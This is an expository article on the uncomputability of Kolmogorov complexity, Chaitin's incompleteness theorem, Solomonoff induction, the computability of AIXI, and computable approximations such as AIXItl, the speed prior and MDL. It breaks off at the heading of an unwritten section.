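# The uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity and the limits of ideal induction

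## Kolmogorov complexity and the proof that no program computes it

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. It is the central quantity of algorithmic information theory, a field between computer science and logic that measures the information in a single object without treating the object as a draw from a probability distribution. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces the idea to independent work by Ray Solomonoff on induction in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov on information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin on randomness in 1966. Solomonoff's work led to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that favours short programs, and later to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. No computer can run either of them exactly, and Kolmogorov complexity has the same kind of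 limit, since no program can compute it for every string.

For an exact definition, fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable interpreter. Write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million zeros has a very small K. The program "print 0 a million times" produces it, and since the number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write, the whole program might fit in a hundred bits or so. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record and a command to print it, so K is about a million bits. K differs from measures based on symbol frequencies, as the digits of π show. Their frequencies look like those of random digits, so a code based on frequencies saves nothing, but a short program can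 print any number of them by summing a series.

Most modern work also requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine must detect the end of a program from the program's own bits, without a blank space to mark it. This increases the complexity of an n-bit string by at most a term of order log n. It also ensures that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights 2^(−|p|) of all the programs that stop add up to at most 1. Solomonoff's original sum, which lacked this requirement, was infinite.

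### The choice of machine

Different machines give different values of K, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter. Suppose that a 500-bit LISP program prints x, and that an interpreter for LISP, written in Python, takes 40,000 bits. The interpreter followed by the LISP program is a Python description of x that is 40,500 bits long. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, so the shortest Python description of any string is at most 40,000 bits longer than its shortest LISP description. An interpreter for Python, written in LISP, gives the other half of the inequality.

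A difference of 40,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it is far larger than a string of 100 bits. For such a short string, the theorem allows K to be 5 on one machine and 100 on another. Anyone can design a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints any chosen string. The choice of machine can also determine which of two strings counts as simpler, since a gap smaller than 2c between their complexities on U may reverse on V. Bédard grants that the constant may be large but sets it aside because it becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. That is reasonable for theorems about what happens as strings grow, but it doesn't help with a single short string.

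### Most strings have no short description

There are 2^n strings of length n. The programs more than 10 bits shorter than n number at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1,

and each of them prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of length n have a description more than 10 bits shorter than themselves. For a saving of more than 20 bits the figure is under one in a million. Even these fractions are generous to the short programs, many of which never stop, or print strings of some other length, or duplicate one another's output.

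A million fair coin tosses therefore have K of at least 999,990 with probability above 99.9%. The argument does not show which strings are complex, though, and it is impossible to prove that any particular long string is.

### Berry's paradox, turned into a proof

Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell published a paradox that he credited to G. G. Berry. Chaitin's 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox* gives a version about the smallest positive integer that no phrase of fewer than a billion words can specify. Such an integer must exist, because there are only finitely many phrases of that length but infinitely many positive integers. But this description specifies the integer in far fewer than a billion words.

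The paradox is a puzzle about the word "specify" when stated in ordinary English, but replacing phrases with programs turns it into a proof that K is uncomputable. Suppose that some 10,000-bit program computes K for every string.

1. Write a second program around it. The new program goes through all strings in order of length, uses the first program to find the K of each, and stops at the first string whose K exceeds 1,000,000. It prints that string, z.
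2. The search must end. Only finitely many programs have 1,000,000 bits or fewer, so only finitely many strings have a K that low, and sooner or later the search runs past them.
3. Add up the length. The first program takes 10,000 bits. The loop, the comparison and the number 1,000,000 take perhaps 1,000 more, for a total of about 11,000.
4. An 11,000-bit program has now printed z, so K(z) is at most 11,000. But the search picked z because K(z) is above 1,000,000.

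Both cannot be true, so the 10,000-bit program does not exist. The same argument rules out longer programs. For a program of a billion bits, a threshold of a trillion is enough, and writing a trillion instead of a million takes only about 20 more bits. Bédard's general version rules out a program of s bits whenever the threshold B satisfies s + c + 2 log₂ B + 1 < B, where c accounts for the fixed instructions. Some B always satisfies this, because the right-hand side grows much faster than the left.

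The phrase "the first string with K above a million" still picks out exactly one string, but it doesn't give a program that outputs that string, and K measures only the length of such programs.

A program that may leave some strings unanswered, but never gives a wrong value of K, can answer for only finitely many strings. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) reproduces a proof of this, which assumes that the program answers for infinitely many strings and runs the same search over an infinite list of them.

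### Upper bounds that only fall

A program can still approximate K(x) from above. Its first estimate is the length of a program that quotes x in full. At each stage t = 1, 2, 3, ..., it runs every program of up to t bits for t steps. Whenever one of them prints x, halts, and is shorter than the current estimate, its length becomes the new estimate. The step limit keeps a program that loops forever from holding up the others. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x) because the shortest program for x halts after finitely many steps. An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound, but it relies on a single decoding program instead of searching through all programs.

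The search never shows when its estimate has reached K(x). Suppose that the estimate for a 1,000-bit string is 600 after a trillion steps, while some 300-bit program is still running. That program may eventually print the string, or it may run forever. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) states that the estimate reaches K(x) at a finite step that we cannot bound. If a program could bound that step, it could run the search up to the bound and output K(x), which would make K computable.

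A quantity is *computable* if a program that always stops can produce it, either exactly or within any error one asks for. It is *upper semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never rise and that converge on it, and *lower semicomputable* if a program can do the same with estimates that never fall. K is upper semicomputable. The halting probability Ω, which is the chance that the universal machine ever stops when fair coin tosses supply the bits of its program, is lower semicomputable. A program can approximate Ω by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a total each time a program p stops, so that the total rises towards Ω.

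A quantity is *limit computable* if its estimates converge to it but may rise or fall along the way, again with no indication of how close they are. K(x) − K(y) is an example, because its estimate falls when the estimate of K(x) falls and rises when the estimate of K(y) falls. Every estimate of a semicomputable quantity such as K(x) is a bound on one side, in this case an upper bound, but an estimate of K(x) − K(y) may be too high or too low.

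### The halting problem, in both directions

Everything above depends on programs that may or may not stop. The halting problem is to decide, for any given program, whether it ever stops. Solving it would settle many open questions in mathematics. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so deciding whether it stops would settle the conjecture.

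Alan Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem. Chaitin (1982) gives a compact proof in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*. He numbers all programs and defines F(N) as one more than the output of program N on input N, or zero if that run never stops. If a program could solve the halting problem, some program would compute F. If that program were number M, its output on input M would be F(M), so F(M) would equal F(M) + 1, which is impossible.

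A program that solved the halting problem could also be used to compute K(x). It would let us go through all programs in order of length, skip those that never halt, and run the others until one prints x. The length of that program is K(x). *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) shows that to find every string with a K of n or less, along with its complexity, it is enough to know how many programs of up to n bits halt, a number that fits in n + 1 bits. We can run all these programs in parallel until that many have halted. The rest never will, so the outputs already collected determine the complexity of each of those strings.

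Conversely, access to K would let us solve the halting problem. Suppose we want to know whether a 500-bit program p halts. We look up the true K of every 1,000-bit string, then run the falling estimates until they all reach their true values, which takes some number of stages t. If p has not halted within t steps, it never will. Suppose instead that it halted after T steps, where T is larger than t. Then a program without access to K could run p, count its steps, run the estimates for T stages, and print the first 1,000-bit string whose estimate is at least 1,000. The estimates would be exact by then, and the counting argument guarantees that such a string exists. But this program consists of p plus a few hundred bits of instructions, so it would be shorter than 1,000 bits and still print a string whose K is at least 1,000, which is a contradiction. The same method decides longer programs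 if we use longer strings.

So a solution to either problem would solve the other. K is exactly as uncomputable as the halting problem, neither more nor less.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

In his 1974 paper, Chaitin showed that there is also a limit to proving, for particular strings, that no short program prints them. For every consistent formal theory that can express basic arithmetic, with axioms and rules that a program can check, there is a number L such that the theory proves no statement of the form "K(x) > L" for any string x. Yet K(x) is greater than L for all but finitely many strings.

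The proof adapts Berry's paradox by adding the word "provably". Suppose that a program listing the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, takes 5,000 bits, an illustrative figure from Bédard. We can extend this program to go through all proofs in order of length until it finds one that proves "K(x) > 10,000" for some x, and then print that x. The number 10,000 adds 14 bits and the other instructions add a few hundred, so the whole program stays well under 10,000 bits. If the search succeeded, it would print a string whose K is below 10,000, although ZFC had proved the opposite. ZFC could also prove, step by step, that the program prints x, and would then contradict itself. So if ZFC is consistent, the search runs forever and no such proof exists.

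If you toss a coin 20,000 times, the chance that the resulting sequence has a K of 10,000 or less is below 1 in 2^9,999. Its K is almost certainly above 10,000, but ZFC could not prove it.

*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) reports a machine-checked version of the argument in Agda, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. The AI model Claude wrote all of the code under Coquand's supervision. It got stuck on bounding how many steps the simulated programs need, and finished after Coquand suggested a known method. This version of the theorem is constructive and gives a concrete value for L and a procedure that converts any proof of "K(x) > L" into a proof that 0 = 1. The underlying theory is a very weak arithmetic without quantifiers, so the result does not depend on the strength of set theory.

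### What the bound measures

Everyone in this debate accepts the theorem, but they disagree about what a theory's L, the limit on the lower bounds it can prove for K(x), shows about the theory. In 1974 Chaitin proved that a theory with n bits of axioms can establish "K(x) > m" only if m < n + c, where c does not depend on the axioms. In 1982 he argued more broadly that axioms have a weight, and that a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of them. On this view, incompleteness is natural and widespread because axioms contain too little information, and mathematicians should adopt new axioms more freely, somewhat as physicists adopt new laws.

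Michiel van Lambalgen attacked this reading in *Algorithmic information theory* (1989). *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) summarises and extends the objection. Infinitely many theories of increasing strength lie between Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and the far stronger set theory ZF. They all share the same least possible L, so this bound is a poor gauge of a theory's strength.

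Raatikainen then uses the constant in the invariance theorem by renumbering all programs so that the one that searches a theory's proofs for a string of complexity above zero gets the number zero. The least L is then zero, whether the theory is set theory or the weakest arithmetic. Another renumbering makes L arbitrarily large while the axioms stay simple. Raatikainen grants that these codings are bizarre, and a defender of Chaitin can add that they only change c, so the inequality m < n + c still holds.

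A second argument against using L to measure a theory's strength doesn't depend on odd codings. Raatikainen traces the least L to the first program that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. As long as the theory cannot rule out that this program will eventually print x, it cannot prove a larger lower bound on K(x). Suppose we add to a very weak arithmetic a finite list of true axioms stating that certain programs never halt. With the right list, the resulting theory has a larger L than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, yet it still proves hardly any mathematics. I find no answer to this example in Chaitin's inequality, which limits what a theory can prove about K but gives no reason to treat that limit as a measure of everything else the theory can do.

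Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, try to preserve Chaitin's principle by changing the measure of complexity. As Chaitin had also noticed, arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every n, and the K of those sentences grows without limit, so any theory that proves them all has theorems far more complex than its axioms. Their measure subtracts length from complexity, δ(x) = K(x) − |x|, and so stays low for long but routine sentences. They prove that the theorems of each sound theory of the relevant kind have a δ no higher than some fixed number N, and that changing how sentences are encoded shifts δ by at most a constant.

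Their proof, however, uses only the grammar of the formal language. Every theorem is a well-formed sentence, and the grammar ensures that the K of a well-formed sentence exceeds its length by at most a constant. The same bound holds for well-formed sentences that the theory cannot prove, so a high δ can hardly be what makes them unprovable. Calude and Jürgensen also concede the point that Raatikainen pressed hardest, that N depends on the encoding and that it makes no sense to measure a theory's power by N.

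In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) judges that a newer defence, based on later extensions of the theorem, also fails. Porter suggests a more modest reading, in which the theorem describes a trade-off between adopting a sufficiently strong definition of randomness and being able to certify that a string is random. This reading requires no claim about the weight of axioms, and it matches the behaviour of the falling estimates. Anyone can show that a string has a short description by producing one, but when the best known description is much longer than L bits, the theory cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

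## How far Solomonoff induction and AIXI are from being computable

K(x) depends only on the shortest program for x. Solomonoff's method of prediction uses every program whose output begins with x, including those that go on printing forever, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The Solomonoff prior of x is the sum of these weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over the programs p whose output begins with x.

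Here a program ends at the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing x, so adding extra bits after that does not make a new program. M(x) is then the probability that the output begins with x when fair coin tosses supply the program's bits, as they did for Ω.

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning this prior on the symbols seen so far. After x, the probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa)/M(x). Suppose that x is 01 repeated fifty times, and that a 30-bit program prints 01 forever. This program adds 2^(−30) to both M(x) and M(x0). A program that prints 01 fifty times and then switches to 1s must also contain the number fifty and an instruction to switch. If that takes ten more bits, the program adds 2^(−40) to M(x1), about a thousandth as much. If these were the only two programs, the predicted probability of 0 would be about 99.9%.

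### A fixed limit on regret

Adding up programs in this way amounts to mixing predictors. Suppose that predictor number i gives each string x a probability μ_i(x), and fix in advance a positive weight w_i for each predictor, with a total of at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + …

M has this form, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights from the interpreters of the invariance theorem. If a prefix of q bits makes the universal machine simulate another machine, M gives every string at least 2^(−q) times the probability that the other machine gives it.

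A standard measure of a predictor's performance is its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the symbol that actually came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and certainty costs nothing. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so the losses add up, and the total loss of predictor i on x is −log₂ μ_i(x). Its weighted term is only one part of the mixture, so ξ(x) is at least w_i μ_i(x). The mixture's regret, meaning its extra loss compared with predictor i, is therefore

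log₂ (μ_i(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ −log₂ w_i.

The mixture loses at most 100 bits more than a predictor with weight 2^(−100), even over a trillion symbols. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from.

If the data follow a computable rule, and the predictor that uses that rule has weight 2^(−100), that predictor loses nothing and the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. Each time the mixture gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. The bound does not limit how late these failures can occur. For data from a random but computable source, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

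### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can do as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, and the argument is short in its modern form.

For any computable predictor p, there is an endless computable sequence that p predicts badly. A program can print it by repeatedly running p on the bits printed so far and printing a next bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor p therefore loses at least one bit per step, or at least 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. A second computable predictor can run the same program, give each bit a probability of 1, and lose nothing, so the regret of p against it grows without limit. In contrast, a mixture that gave the second predictor a weight of 2^(−100) would lose at most 100 bits on the same sequence.

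A computable predictor may compute its probabilities only approximately, to within any requested error. With an error of 0.001, the program can still pick a bit whose probability is at most 0.501, so p loses at least 997 bits in 1,000 steps. Another computable predictor may do well on this sequence, but the same construction produces a different sequence on which that predictor fails.

Putnam was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg reconstructs the exchange in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam required that the formula be computable, in a fairly weak sense, and that it eventually give more than 1/2 to the next instance of any true computable pattern. He proved that no formula can do both. Carnap answered that some computable patterns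 do not deserve attention. No physicist, he wrote, would seriously consider a law like Putnam's example, in which the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. He proposed to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's proof does not apply to this restricted set of laws, but a formula limited to them cannot learn every computable pattern, and Putnam held that ordinary scientific methods could establish the law about primes.

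Putnam also claimed that another method could meet both requirements. It accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and it will settle on the true one if somebody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that the claim depends entirely on this condition. Once we fix a computable procedure for proposing hypotheses, the method is a computable predictor and so fails on the diagonal sequence. The result also extends beyond Carnap's logic, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that Oakes published a similar one in statistics in 1985.

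### Semimeasures, and why the escape is partial

A mixture of all computable predictors would satisfy the regret bound against each of them, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Solomonoff noted its uncomputability in 1964. To compute the mixture, a program would have to list the computable predictors, but no algorithm can filter out the many programs that look like predictors but at some point fail to finish a prediction.

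Solomonoff's other proposals, which Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin later made rigorous, include the stalling programs. A list of all programs is easy to produce, and including the stalling ones also blocks the diagonal step. When that step adds one to a program's output, as in the proof of Turing's theorem on the halting problem, it gives a contradiction only if the program has an output.

The probabilities M gives to the continuations of a string may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, a program that prints 01 and then runs forever without printing anything more adds to M(01) but not to M(010) or M(011), so M(010) + M(011) is less than M(01). A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. M gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable semimeasure. It is itself one, because a program can approach M(x) from below, as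 it can Ω, by adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p has printed x.

M itself is still not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* with Putnam's sequence, which is built so that M gives each new bit a probability of at most 1/2. If M were computable, the sequence would be too, so it would have some positive weight in the mixture, say 2^(−100). M would then give every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). But M gives the first 101 bits a probability of at most 2^(−101), which is a contradiction.

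Prediction needs the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and the ratio is harder to approximate than M. Its estimate rises when the estimate of M(xa) rises and falls when the estimate of M(x) rises. The ratio is therefore limit computable, like the difference K(x) − K(y). Leike and Hutter proved that it is not lower semicomputable. Their proof relies on a sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it, although M's probability for the copy never settles at 1. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof:

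1. Suppose that a program could approach M's predictions from below. Run it on longer and longer strings of 1s, all in parallel, until its estimate for another 1 passes 1/2. This must happen, because an endless run of 1s is computable and M's predictions converge on it.
2. An estimate from below is a guaranteed lower bound, so M's true prediction for another 1 is also above 1/2. Make the next bit 0.
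3. Add 1s again until the estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, put in another 0, and repeat this forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions must converge on it. Yet M gives more than 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

The construction fails if the estimates are only limit computable, because an estimate above 1/2 may later fall back below it.

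So M escapes Putnam's argument, but the predictions that anyone would use M to make do not. Mixing all limit-computable predictors doesn't help either. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's original construction, run on a machine that can also look up the answer to any halting question, defeats every limit-computable candidate, and that the same problem recurs at every higher level of uncomputability.

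One way to fix the missing probability is Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The result predicts just as well as M and is still limit computable. The other way is to discard every program that prints only finitely many symbols, which requires knowing whether each program will keep printing symbols forever. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines the resulting mixture is not even limit computable.

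### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from predicting a sequence to choosing actions. At each step t, an agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI uses a mixture ξ of all lower semicomputable environments, with each environment ν weighted by 2^(−K(ν)). This mixture is the counterpart of M for an agent whose actions affect its percepts.

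AIXI picks the action that leads to the highest expected reward under ξ, assuming that it will also choose best at every later step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the best achievable value after a history h as

V(h) = (1/Γ_t) · lim_{m→∞} max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m).

The discounts γ_t, which have a finite sum, weight each step's reward. Dividing by Γ_t, the sum of the discounts from step t on, keeps the value between 0 and 1. The alternating maxima and sums describe a game-tree search like a chess program's, except that it averages over chance outcomes instead of assuming an opponent's best reply. A version with a finite lifetime stops the search at a fixed step m and weights all rewards up to then equally.

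AIXI's formula contains no separate rule for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly resolving the trade-off between exploring and collecting known rewards. An action that reveals which environment the agent is in can lead to better choices later, and the expected reward already includes that gain.

### An environment that pays only for departures

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy, π. Then we can construct an environment that runs π alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as π prescribes, and a reward of 1 at every step from the agent's first departure onward. This environment is computable because π is, so it has a positive weight in the mixture, say 2^(−500).

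In this environment AIXI follows π and earns nothing. The mixture learns to predict the results of the actions AIXI takes, so the expected value of continuing with π falls towards 0 and eventually drops below 2^(−500).

Suppose the agent departs from π at that point. The environment that rewards departure has given every percept so far a probability of 1, so updating on the history has not reduced its weight below 2^(−500). Because this environment would give the full reward from then on, the expected value of departing is at least 2^(−500), which is more than the expected value of following π. AIXI would therefore depart, so π is not its policy.

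The real AIXI avoids this contradiction only because no computable environment can reproduce its choices.

### Ties, endings and near-optimal actions

This proof rules out a program that outputs AIXI's actions, but not one whose guesses eventually settle on them. Leike and Hutter place AIXI more exactly using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels of uncomputability. The level above limit computable contains the problems that would be limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program halts. The next level is defined the same way, with an oracle for the halting problem of those machines, and so on.

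Ties between actions add a level. If two actions have different values, convergent estimates eventually show which is better. If both are worth exactly 0.7, the estimates may change order forever, so a choice based on them may never settle. Either action is optimal, but applying a fixed tie-breaking rule requires knowing that the values are equal.

Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which this difficulty is unavoidable. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 1 in the i-th part of a mixture only if a given program halts on input i. The two actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the second action reveals whether it does. No limit-computable method can decide this for every program. The result holds for an agent that is optimal in this specially built environment, but not for AIXI's universal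 mixture.

The problem goes away if the agent switches actions only when the estimate for another action is higher by more than a small tolerance, say 0.01. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch is a real improvement, so the switching stops, and the final choice is at worst slightly below the best. If the tolerance halves at each step, the total loss over an endless run also stays small. An agent is called ε-optimal if its expected reward always stays within ε of the best.

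The formula for V(h) creates a separate difficulty when environments can end. It multiplies the total reward up to step m by the probability of all the percepts up to step m, and then lets m grow. Mixtures of semimeasures include environments that may stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 once and the environment continues forever without further reward. After the first action, any percept sequence longer than one step has probability zero, so the formula gives that action a value of 0, below the second action's 0.01.

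Leike and Hutter call this the iterative definition. Their recursive definition multiplies each reward only by the probability of the percepts up to that reward's step, so a reward still counts if the environment later stops producing percepts. The recursive value is also easier to approximate. Because rewards are never negative, a longer horizon never lowers the total, and a single increasing estimate can cover both longer horizons and more computing time. In the iterative definition, a longer horizon can lower the total as environments stop producing percepts, so the approximation needs a limit over computing time inside a limit over the horizon.

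It is debatable whether the missing probability represents a chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. They show that the recursive value also follows from this reading, using a method for taking expectations when probabilities do not add up to 1, so the recursive definition does not depend on the death interpretation.

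The table gives Leike and Hutter's bounds for AIXI. The last column lists a question that one could answer from AIXI's exact or ε-optimal choices on some universal machine.

| Definition of AIXI | Exact version is at most | Some ε-optimal version is at most | Question its choices would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, endless with discounting | two levels above limit computable | one level above limit computable | Does a program halt on every input? |
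| Iterative, finite lifetime | one level above limit computable | limit computable | Does a program halt? |
| Recursive, either horizon | one level above limit computable | limit computable | Does a program halt? |

The paper's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. The table supports this only for the iterative definition with discounting, and only on universal machines built for the purpose. In the other rows, an upper bound above limit computable does not show that AIXI is that hard, and the last column rules out only computability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adopts the recursive definition as standard and repeats the unqualified statement, but again proves only that AIXI is uncomputable under that definition. These results leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable. However, on every universal machine,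 some ε-optimal version of recursive AIXI is limit computable.

On certain machines, even that version cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter build a mixture that gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment with two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other runs a given program, and gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts and no further percepts if it does not. Whether or not the program halts, this environment gives the better action a weighted lead of at least 1/4. The rest of the mixture has a weight of 1/8, so it can reduce that lead by at most 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of the best value must therefore choose the better action, so its choices would solve the halting problem.

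An ε-optimal policy becomes computable if the agent knows its environment, the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, and the discounts are computable. Rewards beyond some finite horizon can add at most ε/2 to the value, and a program can search the tree up to that horizon. An exactly optimal policy is still only limit computable, because the agent may have to detect when two actions have equal value.

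## Computable approximations and what each gives up

Any method a computer can run must limit something that Solomonoff induction and AIXI leave unlimited, such as the running time of programs or the range of hypotheses. Hutter proposed the approximation that stays closest to AIXI in the 2000 report that introduced it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

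### AIXItl

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula but mix only environments whose programs have at most l bits and run within t steps. The agent still has to search every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. Hutter notes that in chess it would outperform only brute-force players, which play very poorly under a reasonable time limit.

His better algorithm, which he named AIXItl in the later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, searches through policies instead. A policy here is a program that reads the history and prints an action together with a number, its estimate of the total reward it would go on to collect. The true value of a policy is its expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments. AIXItl works as follows:

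1. Go through all strings of l_P bits and keep those that are valid proofs, in a fixed formal system, that some policy never overestimates its true value on any history.
2. Of the policies with such a proof, discard those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining policy on the history so far, for at most t steps. If a policy doesn't finish, count its estimate as zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

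The proofs guarantee that every estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value. Otherwise, a policy that always printed an enormous number would win every cycle. Good policies can have such proofs because the value Hutter uses is lower semicomputable, so a policy can approximate its own value from below and print the figure it has reached when time runs out.

Hutter proves that on every history AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any policy within the three limits. The guarantee compares estimates, not rewards, so it is weaker than it sounds. AIXItl would select a mediocre chess program that can justify an estimate of 0.2 over one that wins most of its games but can justify only 0.1. Hutter concedes that some policies may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. The proof requirement also excludes policies that never overestimate their value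 but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than l_P. And since the selected policy can change from one cycle to the next, a policy may have to take over a plan that another began.

Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 1,000 bits (125 bytes), that means running about 10^301 programs. The proof search runs only once but takes on the order of l_P · 2^(l_P) steps, and Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l. He also expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge "in a sense" on AIXI's as t and l grow, but gives no proof.

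### Charging for running time

AIXItl ignores any program that needs more than t steps, but does not penalize slower programs within that limit. A gentler method is to set no limit and penalize programs for longer running times. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists two such methods among the relatives of Kolmogorov complexity: Leonid Levin's universal search of 1973 and Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002.

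Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time. If a 20-bit program finds the answer in 1,000 steps, the search finds it within about a billion steps (2^20 × 1,000), plus the time for checking. One extra bit of program length therefore lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time. The search needs no limits set in advance and no proofs, but it cannot check a prediction until the next symbol arrives.

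The speed prior applies the same trade-off between program length and running time to prediction. It is defined by running programs in phases. In phase i, each program p gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, and if it prints a string beginning with x in that time, it adds 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|) to the prior of x. The phases after phase i add at most 2^(−i) in total, so we can compute the prior to any desired accuracy by stopping after finitely many phases. The speed prior is therefore computable, unlike M.

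A program p that prints x in t steps first succeeds in a phase numbered about |p| + log₂ t, so the predictor's total loss on x is at most about 2|p| + log₂ t bits. For a 100-bit program that runs for a trillion steps, this bound is about 240 bits. Putnam's diagonal argument still applies. On the sequence built to defeat the speed prior, the loss grows by at least one bit per symbol, so log₂ t must grow at least as fast, which means that any program printing the sequence must roughly double its running time with each new symbol. The speed prior gives up a fixed limit on regret, but the regret becomes large only on sequences that are extremely slow to compute.

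### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, gives up the search through all programs. In its most common form, the two-part code, we first state a model H in L(H) bits and then state the data x with the model's help. MDL picks the model with the smallest total,

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H).

We have to fix the list of models and their code before seeing the data, since otherwise we could give a one-bit name to whichever model happened to fit.

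Suppose 100 coin tosses give 80 heads. Under a fair-coin model, each toss takes one bit, for a total of 100. A model with an 80% chance of heads uses 0.32 bits for each head and 2.32 for each tail, so the data take 72.2 bits. We must also encode the bias. A hundred tosses determine it only to within about 1/√100, or 0.1, so we can choose from ten values, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. The total is 75.5 bits, so the biased coin is the better model under MDL. With 55 heads, a bias of 0.55 reduces the data only to 99.3 bits, and adding 3.3 gives 102.6, so the fair coin is better. By this count, the biased coin gives a shorter total once there are at least 61 heads.

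Every model on the list gives its probabilities in finite time, and a program can stop searching once L(H) alone exceeds the best total so far, so it can always find the minimum. For any model H on the list, the smallest total is at most L(H) bits more than the code length of the data under H. This guarantee has the same form as the regret bound for mixtures, with L(H) in place of −log₂ w. No such bound holds for patterns outside the list. A hundred tosses that alternate between heads and tails still take 100 bits under the best coin model, although a very short program prints them. Adding alternation to the list would still leave out other patterns, and listing every possible program would bring back the halting problem.

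In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) work out how far a neural network can escape this trade-off. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest total length on every dataset is within a constant of that of any other two-part code. Universal codes exist, but no program can find their minimum. Shaw and colleagues construct a series of codes, with growing limits on time and memory, for Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Most of the network's weights act as an interpreter for a universal machine, and adjustable inputs hold the program, so the code for the network is as long as the program. More layers allow more computing steps, and a longer context allows more memory. As both grow, the shortest total length falls to the universal minimum, up to a constant.

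That theorem concerns the best weights, which training may never find. Shaw and colleagues also built a version of the objective that ordinary training methods can optimise, and tested it on an algorithmic task. This version correctly favoured a hand-built solution that was highly compressible and generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

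### Context trees in place of programs

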